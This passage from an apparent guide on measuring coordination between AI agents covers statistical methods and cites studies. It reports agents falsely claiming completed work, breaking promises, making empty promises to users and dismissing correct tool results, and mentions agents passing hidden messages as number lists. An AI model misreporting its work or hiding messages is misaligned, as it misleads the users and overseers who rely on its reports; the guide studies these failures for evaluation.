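An evaluator can measure this dependence by running the same task with several wordings and reporting the spread of the scores. Sinishaw and colleagues tested the effect of option order this way. They rotated the action labels, converted the answers back before scoring, and recorded how much the score varied between rotations. Without the rotation, two copies that always picked the first option would have appeared to coordinate.

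### When the agents see different things

Alice can see the animal and Bob can't, so whether a game with a cat and a game with a dog count as the same context depends on what the evaluator is measuring.

Compatibility depends on the actual state of the world, regardless of who can see it. For example, a guess of "cat" is right only if there is a cat, so the evaluator has to record which animal is there.

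When measuring the link between a message and an action, the context should be what the receiver could observe apart from the message. Suppose Alice and Bob always follow the convention "on means cat". If the evaluator separates the games by animal, the light is always on in the cat games and Bob always guesses "cat". Neither the light nor the guess varies within either group, so the conditional mutual information is 0 bits. If the evaluator keeps the groups together, the result is 1 bit, which is correct because Bob's guess depends entirely on the light.

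This is the reverse of the crate example, where pooling hid the link. Both robots could see the crates, and robot 2 needed to know about them to interpret the message, but here Bob can learn about the animal only from the light. Lowe and colleagues advise evaluators to condition on every variable that can affect the other agent's action. That advice needs care when a variable affects the action only through the message, because holding the variable constant removes the information that the message conveys.

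### How finely should an evaluator divide contexts?

In Lowe and colleagues' example, the payoffs are random numbers from a continuous range, so no two games are exactly alike. If every game were its own context, each context would contain only one message and one action, so the conditional mutual information would be 0.

The evaluator can instead group the games by agent 2's best reply to each announcement. There are only four possibilities: copy the announced action, do the opposite, always take action 1 or always take action 2. With independently drawn payoffs, these are equally common. The message matters only in the first two cases, so if agent 1 takes each action equally often, the conditional mutual information is

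$$\tfrac14(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

Splitting the contexts into four groups is enough to reveal a link that does not show up at all in the pooled score. It generally makes sense to separate contexts if they differ in which joint actions are compatible, or if the agents are likely to behave differently in them, as they might in another language. Contexts that differ in other ways can usually share a group. The evaluator should choose the groups, like the coefficient, before seeing the results.

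Small groups give imprecise scores. If an evaluator divides 1,000 independent decisions with 90% agreement equally among 40 contexts, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points overall but about 12 for each context. *FormInv* (2026) tests models on reworded mathematics problems, and its rankings changed considerably between types of rewording. The most extreme reversals, however, involved the two smallest groups, with 24 and 26 problems, so the paper treats the pattern as a general indication, not a precise ordering.

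Mutual information has the further problem that small samples push it upwards. Lowe and colleagues calculated it between random messages and the sender's own actions, where the true value is 0. Over 1,000 test games, the average estimate was 0.001 with two actions and four possible messages, and 0.016 with eight actions and ten messages. A standard approximation for this bias, in bits, is

$$\frac{(|M|-1)(|A|-1)}{2N \ln 2}$$

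where $|M|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible messages and actions, and $N$ is the number of decisions. With four of each and 1,000 decisions, the bias is about 0.006 bits. Dividing the same data into 20 contexts of 50 decisions raises it to about 0.13 bits. To correct for this, the evaluator can shuffle the messages within each context many times, recalculate the score each time, and subtract the average result.

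### Unfamiliar contexts

An operator can use the scores for separate contexts to predict the overall score for a new mix of those contexts. The scores are much less useful for predicting results in an untested context, even one similar to those tested.

Ad-Hoc Conventions is Cat and Dog with ten rounds and different labels. When Hayler and colleagues paired programs written by different models, GPT-5.2's programs had the lowest average score in Cat and Dog (−3.03) and the highest in Ad-Hoc Conventions (62.20). The uncertainties are large, especially for Ad-Hoc Conventions, but the Cat and Dog results alone would have given no reason to choose GPT-5.2 for the longer game.

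Hayler and colleagues describe good performance in their nine games as "necessary but not sufficient" for reliable coordination in the real world. On that view, a low score is more informative than a high one. Agents that can't pass each other in a simulated tunnel will probably have trouble on a narrow road, but success in the tunnel doesn't rule out failure when there are pedestrians. A low score is weaker evidence if the agents failed because of something odd in the game's wording.

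A better way to test generalisation is to hold back some contexts until the agents are finished. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests cooperation between language-model agents this way, with unfamiliar partners and scenarios, to expose strategies that work only in the conditions developers tuned them for.

As with pairs of agents, the number of contexts then matters more than the number of runs in each. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 contexts at random from those the agents will meet, and the agents coordinate reliably in all of them. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the agents would fail in at most about 14% of contexts, because if they failed in 14%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 would be $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%. If the developer picked the 20 contexts for convenience, this limit does not apply.

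## Did the messages produce the agreement?

Two agents can choose compatible actions without communicating. They may have learned the same habits from similar training data. They may observe the same conditions, as when two vehicles both slow down for fog. Or one option may be obvious. For example, people who try to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that the agents' messages helped.

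### How often do models agree in silence?

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players could not send messages. Each city has 14 questions, and each question offers a short list of options, such as five times of the week. Under the "pick" instruction, a player chooses an option. Under "guess", the player tries to name a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both players score only if they match. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

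The main comparison pooled seven open models from three families. They agreed more than people did under "pick". Under the other two instructions they were competitive with people in Amsterdam and clearly worse in Nottingham. The table gives the normalised coordination index, on which random choosers average 1, for people and for two of the families separately:

| Group | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
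|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People agreed only slightly more often than chance when they had no reason to match, and much more often when they did. The models agreed almost as often without a reason to match as with one, so most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits rather than from trying to coordinate.

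Those habits help most among models from the same family. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family agreed more than the mixed group did. They also write that people did better than each family in Nottingham, but the Llama models have the higher average in the figures above. When they mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers to the "coordinate" questions with people's, the index was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

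The models did worst compared with people on three Nottingham questions. Most people chose Saturday night when asked to choose a time of the week, while the models split between two options. The great majority of people chose money when asked to choose a prize, and 87% of pairs would have matched. The models most often chose chocolate, and 54% of pairs would have matched, slightly fewer than when the models were merely picking. The third question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever came first on the list.

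More reasoning did not help. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. In one case, it chose 1978 from a list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, although 2000 was the only year from a different century.

A "culture" prompt worked better. It stated that the model and its partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and should choose accordingly. Agreement rose to the human level or above in both cities. On the Saturday night question, about 95% of pairs would have matched. The prompt did not help with Florida. It also changed the partner from "another LLM" to a local human, so some of the gain may come from the added information about the partner rather than from reasoning about culture.

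### How much do the messages add?

Since silent agreement varies so much with the model, the question and the prompt, an evaluator has to measure it for the agents and task at hand. A *silent baseline* is the same agents on the same task with the message channel removed. Suppose two agents choose compatible actions in 88% of decisions in silence and 92% with messages. The messages have closed a third of the remaining gap:

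$$\frac{C_{\text{messages}} - C_{\text{silent}}}{1 - C_{\text{silent}}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.88}{1 - 0.88} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A rise from 40% to 44% is also four points, but it closes only a fifteenth of the gap.

When the gap is small, this fraction is imprecise. With 1,000 independent decisions in each condition, the four-point gain has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the messages may have closed anywhere from a tenth to more than half of the gap. With 100 decisions in each, the margin is about 8 points, so the messages may have had no effect.

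Messages can also cause some clashes even when they reduce the total. If agents clash in 12 of 100 situations without messages and in 8 with them, the messages might have prevented four clashes and caused none, or prevented ten and caused six. An evaluator who runs every situation both ways can count the prevented and caused clashes separately, although agents that choose at random will produce some changes in each direction even if the messages have no effect.

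### What if silence is also a message?

Removing the channel is a poor control when agents draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a scout robot warns a carrier robot only if a door is blocked, which happens in 20% of runs, and the carrier uses the door unless warned. If an evaluator cuts the channel without telling the carrier, the carrier will use the door every time and be wrong in 20% of runs. If the carrier knew that no warning could arrive, it might check the door itself and be right in, say, 95% of runs.

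| Condition | What the carrier does | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings arrive | Avoids the door only when it is blocked | 100% |
| Channel cut, carrier not told | Always uses the door | 80% |
| Warnings shuffled between runs | Avoids the door in a random 20% of runs | 68% |
| Channel cut, carrier told | Checks the door first | 95% |

The warnings add five points compared with runs in which the carrier knows it is on its own. Secretly cutting the channel makes them appear to add 20, because the carrier still takes silence to mean that the door is clear. The evaluator has therefore given it false information in a fifth of the runs. In the other 80%, the scout had nothing to report, so cutting the channel changes nothing, even though the carrier was relying on the scout's silence.

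If the evaluator replaces every message with zeros after training, agents that learned by trial and error may fail even if the messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks are very sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, and they recommend training a second set of agents from scratch without a channel. That comparison is not decisive either. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) explains that the channel gives the network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the agents never communicate.

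One remedy is to keep sending signals through the channel but make them uninformative. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) studies agents that hear an echo of their own messages. Replacing the echo with constant silence would remove the information but also change the input in other ways. The paper therefore adds a control that preserves how often each symbol and silence occur but breaks the connection with the agent's own current message.

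### Shuffled and swapped messages

An evaluator can apply the same idea between agents by giving the receiver a genuine message from a different run. The message has a normal length and style, but its content doesn't fit the situation. If the agents do just as well with it, they probably did not need the content.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports unusually clear evidence that a message affected the receiver's answers. One model passed another a fact as a list of numbers instead of text. The receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another question. When the researchers replaced the sender's fact, the receiver chose the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases. This change in answers is better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because a confusing message could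 also lower accuracy but would not steer the receiver to a particular answer.

In a second task in the same paper, the receiver scored 9.8% without a message and 0% with a message from another question. A swapped message can therefore be worse than no message, as it was for the carrier robot. The difference in score between real and swapped messages measures how much the receiver depends on the content, and may be larger than the benefit of real messages over no message.

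Swapping can also test whether extra capacity explains a gain. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a language model receives 32 items of internal data from a chess program. The researchers retrained the system with some of these items taken from unrelated positions. The more items they swapped, the worse the system performed, even though the model still received 32 items.

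A changed answer does not by itself show that a receiver used a message, because language models change their answers for many reasons. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) found that receivers changed between 4% and 30% of their answers when given a message about a different question, and between 7% and 75% when only the order of the options was rotated. The evaluator needs to know these rates before attributing a change to a message's content.

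Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, combined silence and swapping to divide a message's effect in two. One model passed its internal state to another, which then solved a mathematics problem. The first part of the effect is the change in accuracy from receiving a message about some other problem. The second is the further change from receiving the message about the right problem. The results, in percentage points, were:

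| Model and test | Total effect | Message about another problem | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school problems | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school problems | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition problems | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition problems | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On the school problems, the content of the messages helped Qwen3-4B, but receiving any message at all did slightly more harm. The two effects nearly cancelled, so a comparison with the silent baseline alone would suggest that messages hardly mattered. On the competition problems, Qwen3-8B made most of its gain even when the messages were about the wrong problem. The tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, so the smaller effects are uncertain. They measured correct answers, but the same subtraction works for compatible actions.

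Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On the school problems, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. The content was useful, but there was no sign that it had to come from a second agent. Similarly, a team of agents may do better after a discussion because each agent had a chance to think, not because they heard each other.

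Swapping messages has also clarified a result from agents that communicate in text. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The models switched actions in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, they also settled more often on the same cooperative action.

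Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text lowered the rate by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when labelled as coming from the partner. For Falcon 3 7B, the real message lowered the rate by 4.4 points and unrelated text lowered it by 4.8, so the message's immediate effect may not have depended on its content.

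Messages reduced Granite 3.3 8B's switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but the latest message alone had almost no effect. Lorè and colleagues think much of the reduction depended on earlier messages and moves. An evaluator who swaps one message at a time can miss effects that build up over a game.

Agents can also communicate through something the swap doesn't change. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to pass on information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they said. Shuffling their words would have made no difference, so an evaluator might have wrongly concluded that they weren't communicating.

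### Trying every message in the same situation

The strongest test is to change the message while holding everything else fixed, and record what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues use this approach to separate *positive listening*, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour, from *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. A robot that announces every turn it makes in an empty room shows positive signalling without positive listening.

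Their measure of listening is the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). In its simplest form, which looks only at the receiver's next action, the evaluator calculates it as follows:

1. Generate a new situation and record what each agent observes.
2. For every possible message $m$, find the probability $p(m)$ that the sender would send it in this situation.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn, without changing anything else, and find the probability $p(a \mid m)$ of each action $a$.
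4. Calculate the mutual information between message and action within this one situation.
5. Repeat for $T$ situations and take the average.

As a formula, this is

$$CIC = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m,a} p_t(m)\,p_t(a \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{p_t(a \mid m)}{p_t(a)}$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the receiver's average probability of action $a$ over all the messages. Suppose the leader in the lift is equally likely to send "push" or "wait". The follower pushes with probability 0.8 after "push" and 0.2 after "wait", which gives 0.28 bits. In a second situation the follower has its back to a wall and pushes whatever the message, which gives 0. The average is 0.14 bits.

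Since each situation has its own score, opposite responses in different situations don't cancel out the way they did for the robots with the crates. But if the sender always sends the same message in a given situation, the formula gives 0 there even if another message would have changed the receiver's action. This happens with Alice's light once the evaluator separates the cat and dog games. Weighting all messages equally solves this, but the score then includes messages the sender might never use.

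In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) suggest a simpler check that also avoids the problem. They count how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. Silence is only one of the alternatives, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how the receiver interprets silence.

Language models can send too many different messages to test them all, so researchers choose a few informative edits. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) compares the original message with no message, the original's facts and reasoning alone, its suggested answer alone, an unrelated message, and a message that recommends the opposite answer. If the suggested answer alone has the same effect as the whole message, the receiver is probably deferring to the sender rather than weighing the sender's reasons.

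Zhang and Emu adapted both of Lowe and colleagues' ideas to language models. They measured positive listening by comparing a receiver's predictions with and without the real message, and causal influence by comparing its predictions after the real message and after a message about another problem. Larger differences did not reliably come with better answers. An evaluator can check whether a message made the receiver's action fit the sender's better by holding the sender's action fixed and comparing average compatibility under the real message and under each alternative.

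### Informative messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues developed CIC after finding agents that appeared to communicate but did not. They trained pairs of agents on games in which one player chooses a row of a payoff table and the other chooses a column, with payoffs that change at random every round. Both agents could see all the payoffs. Before acting, each sent the other one symbol, with no deduction from its payoff.

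Lowe and colleagues measured *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Speaker consistency was far higher than for random messages, and in one pair they examined, an agent clearly signalled what it was about to do. An observer would naturally assume that the agent's partner was using this information.

They then trained new agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent, so no message could affect anything. Speaker consistency was about the same:

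| Payoff table | Speaker consistency, messages delivered | Speaker consistency, messages scrambled | Games where delivered messages had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 89.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 97.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 99.9% |

The agents' rewards hardly differed either. With the smallest table, they averaged 1.43 when messages arrived and 1.42 when messages did not. The last column counts games in which CIC was within 2% of its minimum. In the published results, that minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, not 0 as in the formula above. With four possible messages, a CIC of 1.386 means no influence at all, and the average of 1.408 is only 0.022 higher.

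The signalling was a side effect of how Lowe and colleagues built the agents. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to separate situations by the best action, so the message varied with the action, even when the researchers never trained the part that produced messages. When they used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency nearly disappeared.

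The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because the payoffs already revealed most of what the messages contained. For the same reason, a program that Lowe and colleagues trained to predict the partner's action was about as accurate without the message as with it. They don't claim that such cases are common. Still, an evaluator who reads in a transcript that agents announced plans and then carried them out has found only positive signalling.

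Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed a version of causal influence at the same time and used it in training, giving agents an extra reward when their messages changed what other agents did. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, these agents coordinated better and earned higher collective rewards than agents without the extra reward. But a high CIC means less when influence is rewarded in training, because agents may learn to influence each other for its own sake.

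### Pairs assembled from different conversations

An evaluator who can't rerun the agents can use records of past conversations to build *pseudo-pairs*, which combine one agent's half of a conversation with another agent's half of a different conversation about the same thing. If the two halves agree as well as those of real partners do, the agreement doesn't depend on what the partners said to each other.

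*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a picture game. Both players see 20 abstract shapes. One describes a highlighted shape and the other has to identify it. Over many rounds, people who play together develop short names for the shapes, such as "the batman". Wang and colleagues tested whether AI agents also adapt to a particular partner.

Wang and colleagues recorded 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents over 905 rounds and compared them with an existing set of 42 human pairs. The agents succeeded in 95.0% of rounds and the people in 99.8%. To build pseudo-pairs, the researchers matched rounds from different games that had the same target and came at about the same stage. Where possible, they also matched the number of turns and the outcome.

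They then measured the share of a player's turns that contained wording the other player also used. For the agents, this averaged 97.9% with real partners and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high with a real partner as in a pseudo-pair. Without the pseudo-pairs, the agents' 97.9% would have looked like strong evidence that they had adapted to each other.

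The agents' descriptions ran to about 59 words or word fragments per turn, against 7 for people, so some overlap was almost inevitable. Scores this close to 100% also left little room for the measure to show any adaptation. But the change in description length also suggests that the agents adapted little. When a shape came up for the second time, people cut their description from 29 words to 15 on average, while the agents cut theirs from 72 to 69.

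The result concerns how the agents worded their messages, which still helped the guesser. The guesser could not see which shape was highlighted, so without a description it would have been right about one time in 20. The agents described the shapes well enough to win, but their descriptions would probably have worked for any partner. Wang and colleagues tested only one model, and each agent game ended as soon as a player revealed a shape's label, so the agents had fewer chances than people to develop short names.

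An evaluator can apply the same method to actions by pairing one agent's action with an action that a different agent's partner took in the same context. Cohen's kappa makes a similar comparison across the whole record, but pseudo-pairs make it stricter by matching the context first.

Wang and colleagues call their method a diagnostic check, not a causal test. It can miss a real effect of the messages or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose every pair of delivery robots agrees by message to use the left door. Pseudo-pairs, made up of robots from different conversations, will match as often as real partners, even if all the robots went left only because of the messages. If the evaluator doesn't form pseudo-pairs from robots that faced the same weather, real partners may also match more often than pseudo-pairs only because they were in the same fog.

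## Do agents do what they agreed to do?

Two coding agents can agree on a clear division of work, and then one of them writes something other than what it agreed to. They reached *stated agreement* by accepting the same plan in their messages, but *enacted agreement* requires their actions to fit together as planned. Decision alignment is about actions, so a score based only on the transcript doesn't measure it.

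A score that only counts agreements will often be too high. Suppose two agents agree on a plan in 90% of conversations, and each then carries out its part 85% of the time, independently of the other. Both agree and do their parts in only 65% of cases (0.9 × 0.85²). The score can also be too low, because agents sometimes act compatibly without discussing it.

### The follow-through rate

The *follow-through rate* is the share of explicit commitments that match the agent's later action:

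$$F = \frac{\text{commitments kept}}{\text{commitments that came due}}$$

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by who owes the action, to whom, what the action is, what condition triggers it, how long the agent has, and what would release the agent from it. An evaluator can use this definition to decide which commitments came due. Suppose two coding agents make 20 commitments. For two of them the condition never arises, and for two more the partner releases the agent, so 16 come due. If the agents keep 12 of those, the follow-through rate is 75%. In a negotiation, a new offer may replace an old one, so the evaluator also has to track which commitment still stands.

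Follow-through is a stricter measure than Lowe and colleagues' speaker consistency, which requires only a statistical link between an agent's messages and its actions. An agent that always does the opposite of what it announces has a follow-through rate of 0 but can still have perfect speaker consistency.

An agent can keep a high proportion of its commitments by promising very little, or by promising only what it would have done anyway. The evaluator should therefore also report the number of commitments.

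### Coding agents in separate workspaces

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same starting code. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflicted. The agents could message each other at any time but worked on separate copies of the code and couldn't see each other's changes. A program then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features.

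For comparison, a single agent built both features. The table shows how many tasks succeeded:

| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Messages made no significant difference to the success rate, which averaged 17.1% with them and 17.6% without. They reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, because the agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, with more than 3,000 words in total, about changes to the same function. They agreed on the lines but never discussed the default value of a new setting, and one agent reported the wrong value. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

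Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 26%, the agents failed to communicate something important, such as the answer to a direct question. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add two parameters to a piece of code and later reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one and the tests failed. Its partner was working in a separate copy of the code and could not check the claim.

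In the remaining 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening. The follow-through rate can miss these failures because the first agent may have done exactly what it said. To detect them, the evaluator has to check whether the partner took the announcement into account when it acted.

These shares are imprecise. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for broken promises is about 21% to 46%. The shares also come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents break promises in general or whether successful pairs break fewer.

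### Apologies followed by defection

Promises are easier to check when there are only two actions. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets no penalty and the other gets 10.

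The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. Both then saw the messages and chose their next move. Over 8,160 games, the models cooperated this often in the next round:

| Model | Had defected alone, apologised | Both had defected, apologised | Both had defected, no apology |
|---|---|---|---|
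| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so the last column has no meaningful figure for them. After mutual defection, cooperation was more common when Claude apologised than when it stayed silent, while an apology from Mistral was associated with less cooperation. Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 such games without earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected.

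These are not quite follow-through rates, because an apology doesn't have to contain a promise, though some did. In one game, Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round", and then both copies defected. In another, one copy of Claude proposed that both players choose option B (cooperate) and then chose option A (defect). Its partner had proposed A and chose B, so each copy did what the other had suggested. Ufeoshi and colleagues selected these exchanges as illustrations and warn that they don't show how common such cases are.

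In another game, both copies of Claude proposed choosing option A together and described this as cooperation. Both then chose it, so their follow-through rate was 100%. But option A was defection, which left both players worse off than if they had both cooperated.

Mistral consistently made a similar mistake in a second experiment, where an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty. In all 30 games in which Mistral had cooperated and its partner had defected, Mistral wrote about rebuilding trust, encouraged both players to choose option A, and then chose A itself. Its partner cooperated in 21 of those games. An evaluator should therefore record the action an agent names separately from the result the agent predicts.

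It is also not enough for only one agent to follow through. In the 22 games where Gemini had defected alone and apologised without taking over any penalty, it then cooperated every time, but its partner defected in 18.

### Following instructions while misreading the situation

An agent can follow its instructions and still clash with the agent that gave them. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs in which a planner model sets short-term goals and an actor model chooses the moves. The pairs worked in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. When the planner gave the actor a goal, each model separately filled in a short form about the same scene, with details such as how many boxes there were and what was next to the player. A program then compared the two forms.

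In one puzzle, the actor thought a box was one column further right than it was. It pushed right twice instead of once, which made the puzzle impossible to finish.

The forms conflicted at least once in 85% of failed runs, but the actor departed from the planner's goals in only 31%. Of the runs where a model judge found that the actor had pursued every goal, 83% still contained a conflict.

The 85% does not show that conflicts caused most of the failures. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol disagreed at 41.6% of handovers. If disagreements were independent, a run with four handovers would have an 88% chance of at least one, whether or not it affected the outcome.

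Li and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled test that kept the scene, goal and actor the same and changed only the extra information the actor received. When the goal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol correctly handed control back to the planner in 0.4% of cases without extra information and in 94.5% with the relevant facts. Random values in the same format did not help.

Li and colleagues then tried reconciling the models' readings during a run. When the forms conflicted, the system paused, showed both models the disputed entries, and let them discuss and revise their answers. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6-terra as actor, the success rate in MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. In Sokoban, four pairs of models gained between 3.7 and 11.5 percentage points. On desktop computer tasks, the gain was only about one point over the better of two standard methods.

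Both models needed to take part. For one pair in Sokoban, the full procedure resolved 98% of disagreements, compared with 38% when only the actor could revise its answer. The procedure makes the readings consistent but not necessarily correct, since two models can agree about an object that isn't there.

A tool that checks the result can reveal a shared mistake, but agents may dismiss what it reports. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave two copies of GPT-4o a grid of nine squares to match to a target pattern. One could place only crosses and the other only circles. In one conversation, the checking tool correctly reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed an error in the tool.

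GPT-4o, acting as judge, identified 1,621 problems across 400 conversations on four kinds of puzzle. About 35% were verification failures, which include declaring success too early and losing track of the state of the task. Verification failures appeared in 89% of successful conversations but only 70% of unsuccessful ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may have checked their work more, and so had more chances to make mistakes they could recover from. Failure to use feedback was a better warning sign, appearing in 79% of unsuccessful conversations and 22% of successful ones.

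GPT-4o is an old model and judged its own conversations, so these frequencies are weak evidence about current agents. Instructions aimed at all six types of problem in the study, including an instruction to trust tool results over intuition, raised average success from 60.5% to 70.5%.

### Can a model judge identify commitments?

To calculate a follow-through rate, researchers first have to identify the commitments. Tang and colleagues count "I will remind you tomorrow" as one, but not "I can set reminders", which only describes an ability. They also exclude polite closings and remarks about work the agent does immediately, such as "let me check that" before it uses a tool.

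Their study concerns promises that chatbots make to users. They call a promise *empty* if nothing in the chatbot's tools or setup could carry it out. Four small open-weight models without any tools made an empty promise in 37% of their responses to requests for things such as reminders, and in another 9% they falsely claimed to have completed an action. An agent could make the same kind of promise to another agent, for example by offering to report back later even though it will never run again. An evaluator can count that promise as broken without waiting to see what happens.

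Tang and colleagues compared their automated system with 400 human labels. When it flagged a response as containing a commitment, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the responses that contained one. It also sorted responses into categories such as an empty promise or an honest refusal. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.70, compared with 0.94 between two human labelers.

A judge can bias the follow-through rate by missing commitments that agents keep more or less often than the ones it finds. Suppose agents make 50 firm promises and keep 45, and make 50 vague ones and keep 25. The true rate is 70%. If the judge finds every firm promise but only 20 of the vague ones, 10 of which were kept, the measured rate is 55/70, or 79%.

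Judges do better with clear evidence. Khatua and colleagues gave GPT-5 the messages, code and test results from each run and asked it to label visible symptoms of failure, such as a broken commitment or an unanswered question. It matched human experts in 48 of 50 runs. The researchers still identified the underlying causes by hand, because this took more interpretation. A judge should always see what the agent did, because a message saying "done" doesn't prove that the work was done.

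The evaluator should also report the rate for each task. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured broken commitments over ten rounds of several games. A Llama model broke 10% of its commitments in one game and 99% in another. In a third game, Claude broke all of its commitments in the first round and 6% in the second round.

### When should an agent break a commitment?

If a robot has promised to push a load upward and then sees someone's hand in the way, it should not push. A low follow-through rate may therefore reflect good judgement.

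*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios across six games. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements. Each model also saw the other players' announcements before choosing its action, so a departure could be a sensible response to new information.

One of the games was the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player accepts a smaller one. If every player announces that it won't volunteer and then keeps its word, they all suffer the large loss. Shi and colleagues call a departure from an announcement "win-win" if it benefits the agent without harming the group. If an agent could make such a departure but doesn't, they count it as a missed opportunity.

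Their classification assumes that everyone else does what they announced. If three players all change their minds and volunteer, two of them do so unnecessarily. The two copies of Claude that adopted each other's proposals had a similar problem, because both had new information but neither could tell the other how it would respond.

An evaluator should therefore judge a broken commitment by what the agent knew at the time and whether it warned its partner when it could. Suppose the coding agents that kept 12 of 16 commitments broke three of the other four because the promised changes would have caused bugs, and they warned each other early enough to adapt. Their follow-through rate would still be 75%, but their actions would be compatible in 15 of the 16 cases. Keeping all 16 commitments, including the three harmful ones, would have raised the rate to 100% but reduced the number of compatible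 cases to 13.

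## Can agents agree and still fail the task?

Two agents can divide a job sensibly, do what they agreed to do, and still produce the wrong result. Agents can also make conflicting decisions and still complete the task. An evaluator who scores decision alignment and task success separately can therefore find both, either one alone, or neither.

The pineapple and kettle examples in this table come from *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, in which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had language models control two robots in a simulated home. The case in the last row comes from a similar simulation in *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026). The plate example is hypothetical.

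| Actions | Task | Example | What the scores hide |
|---|---|---|---|
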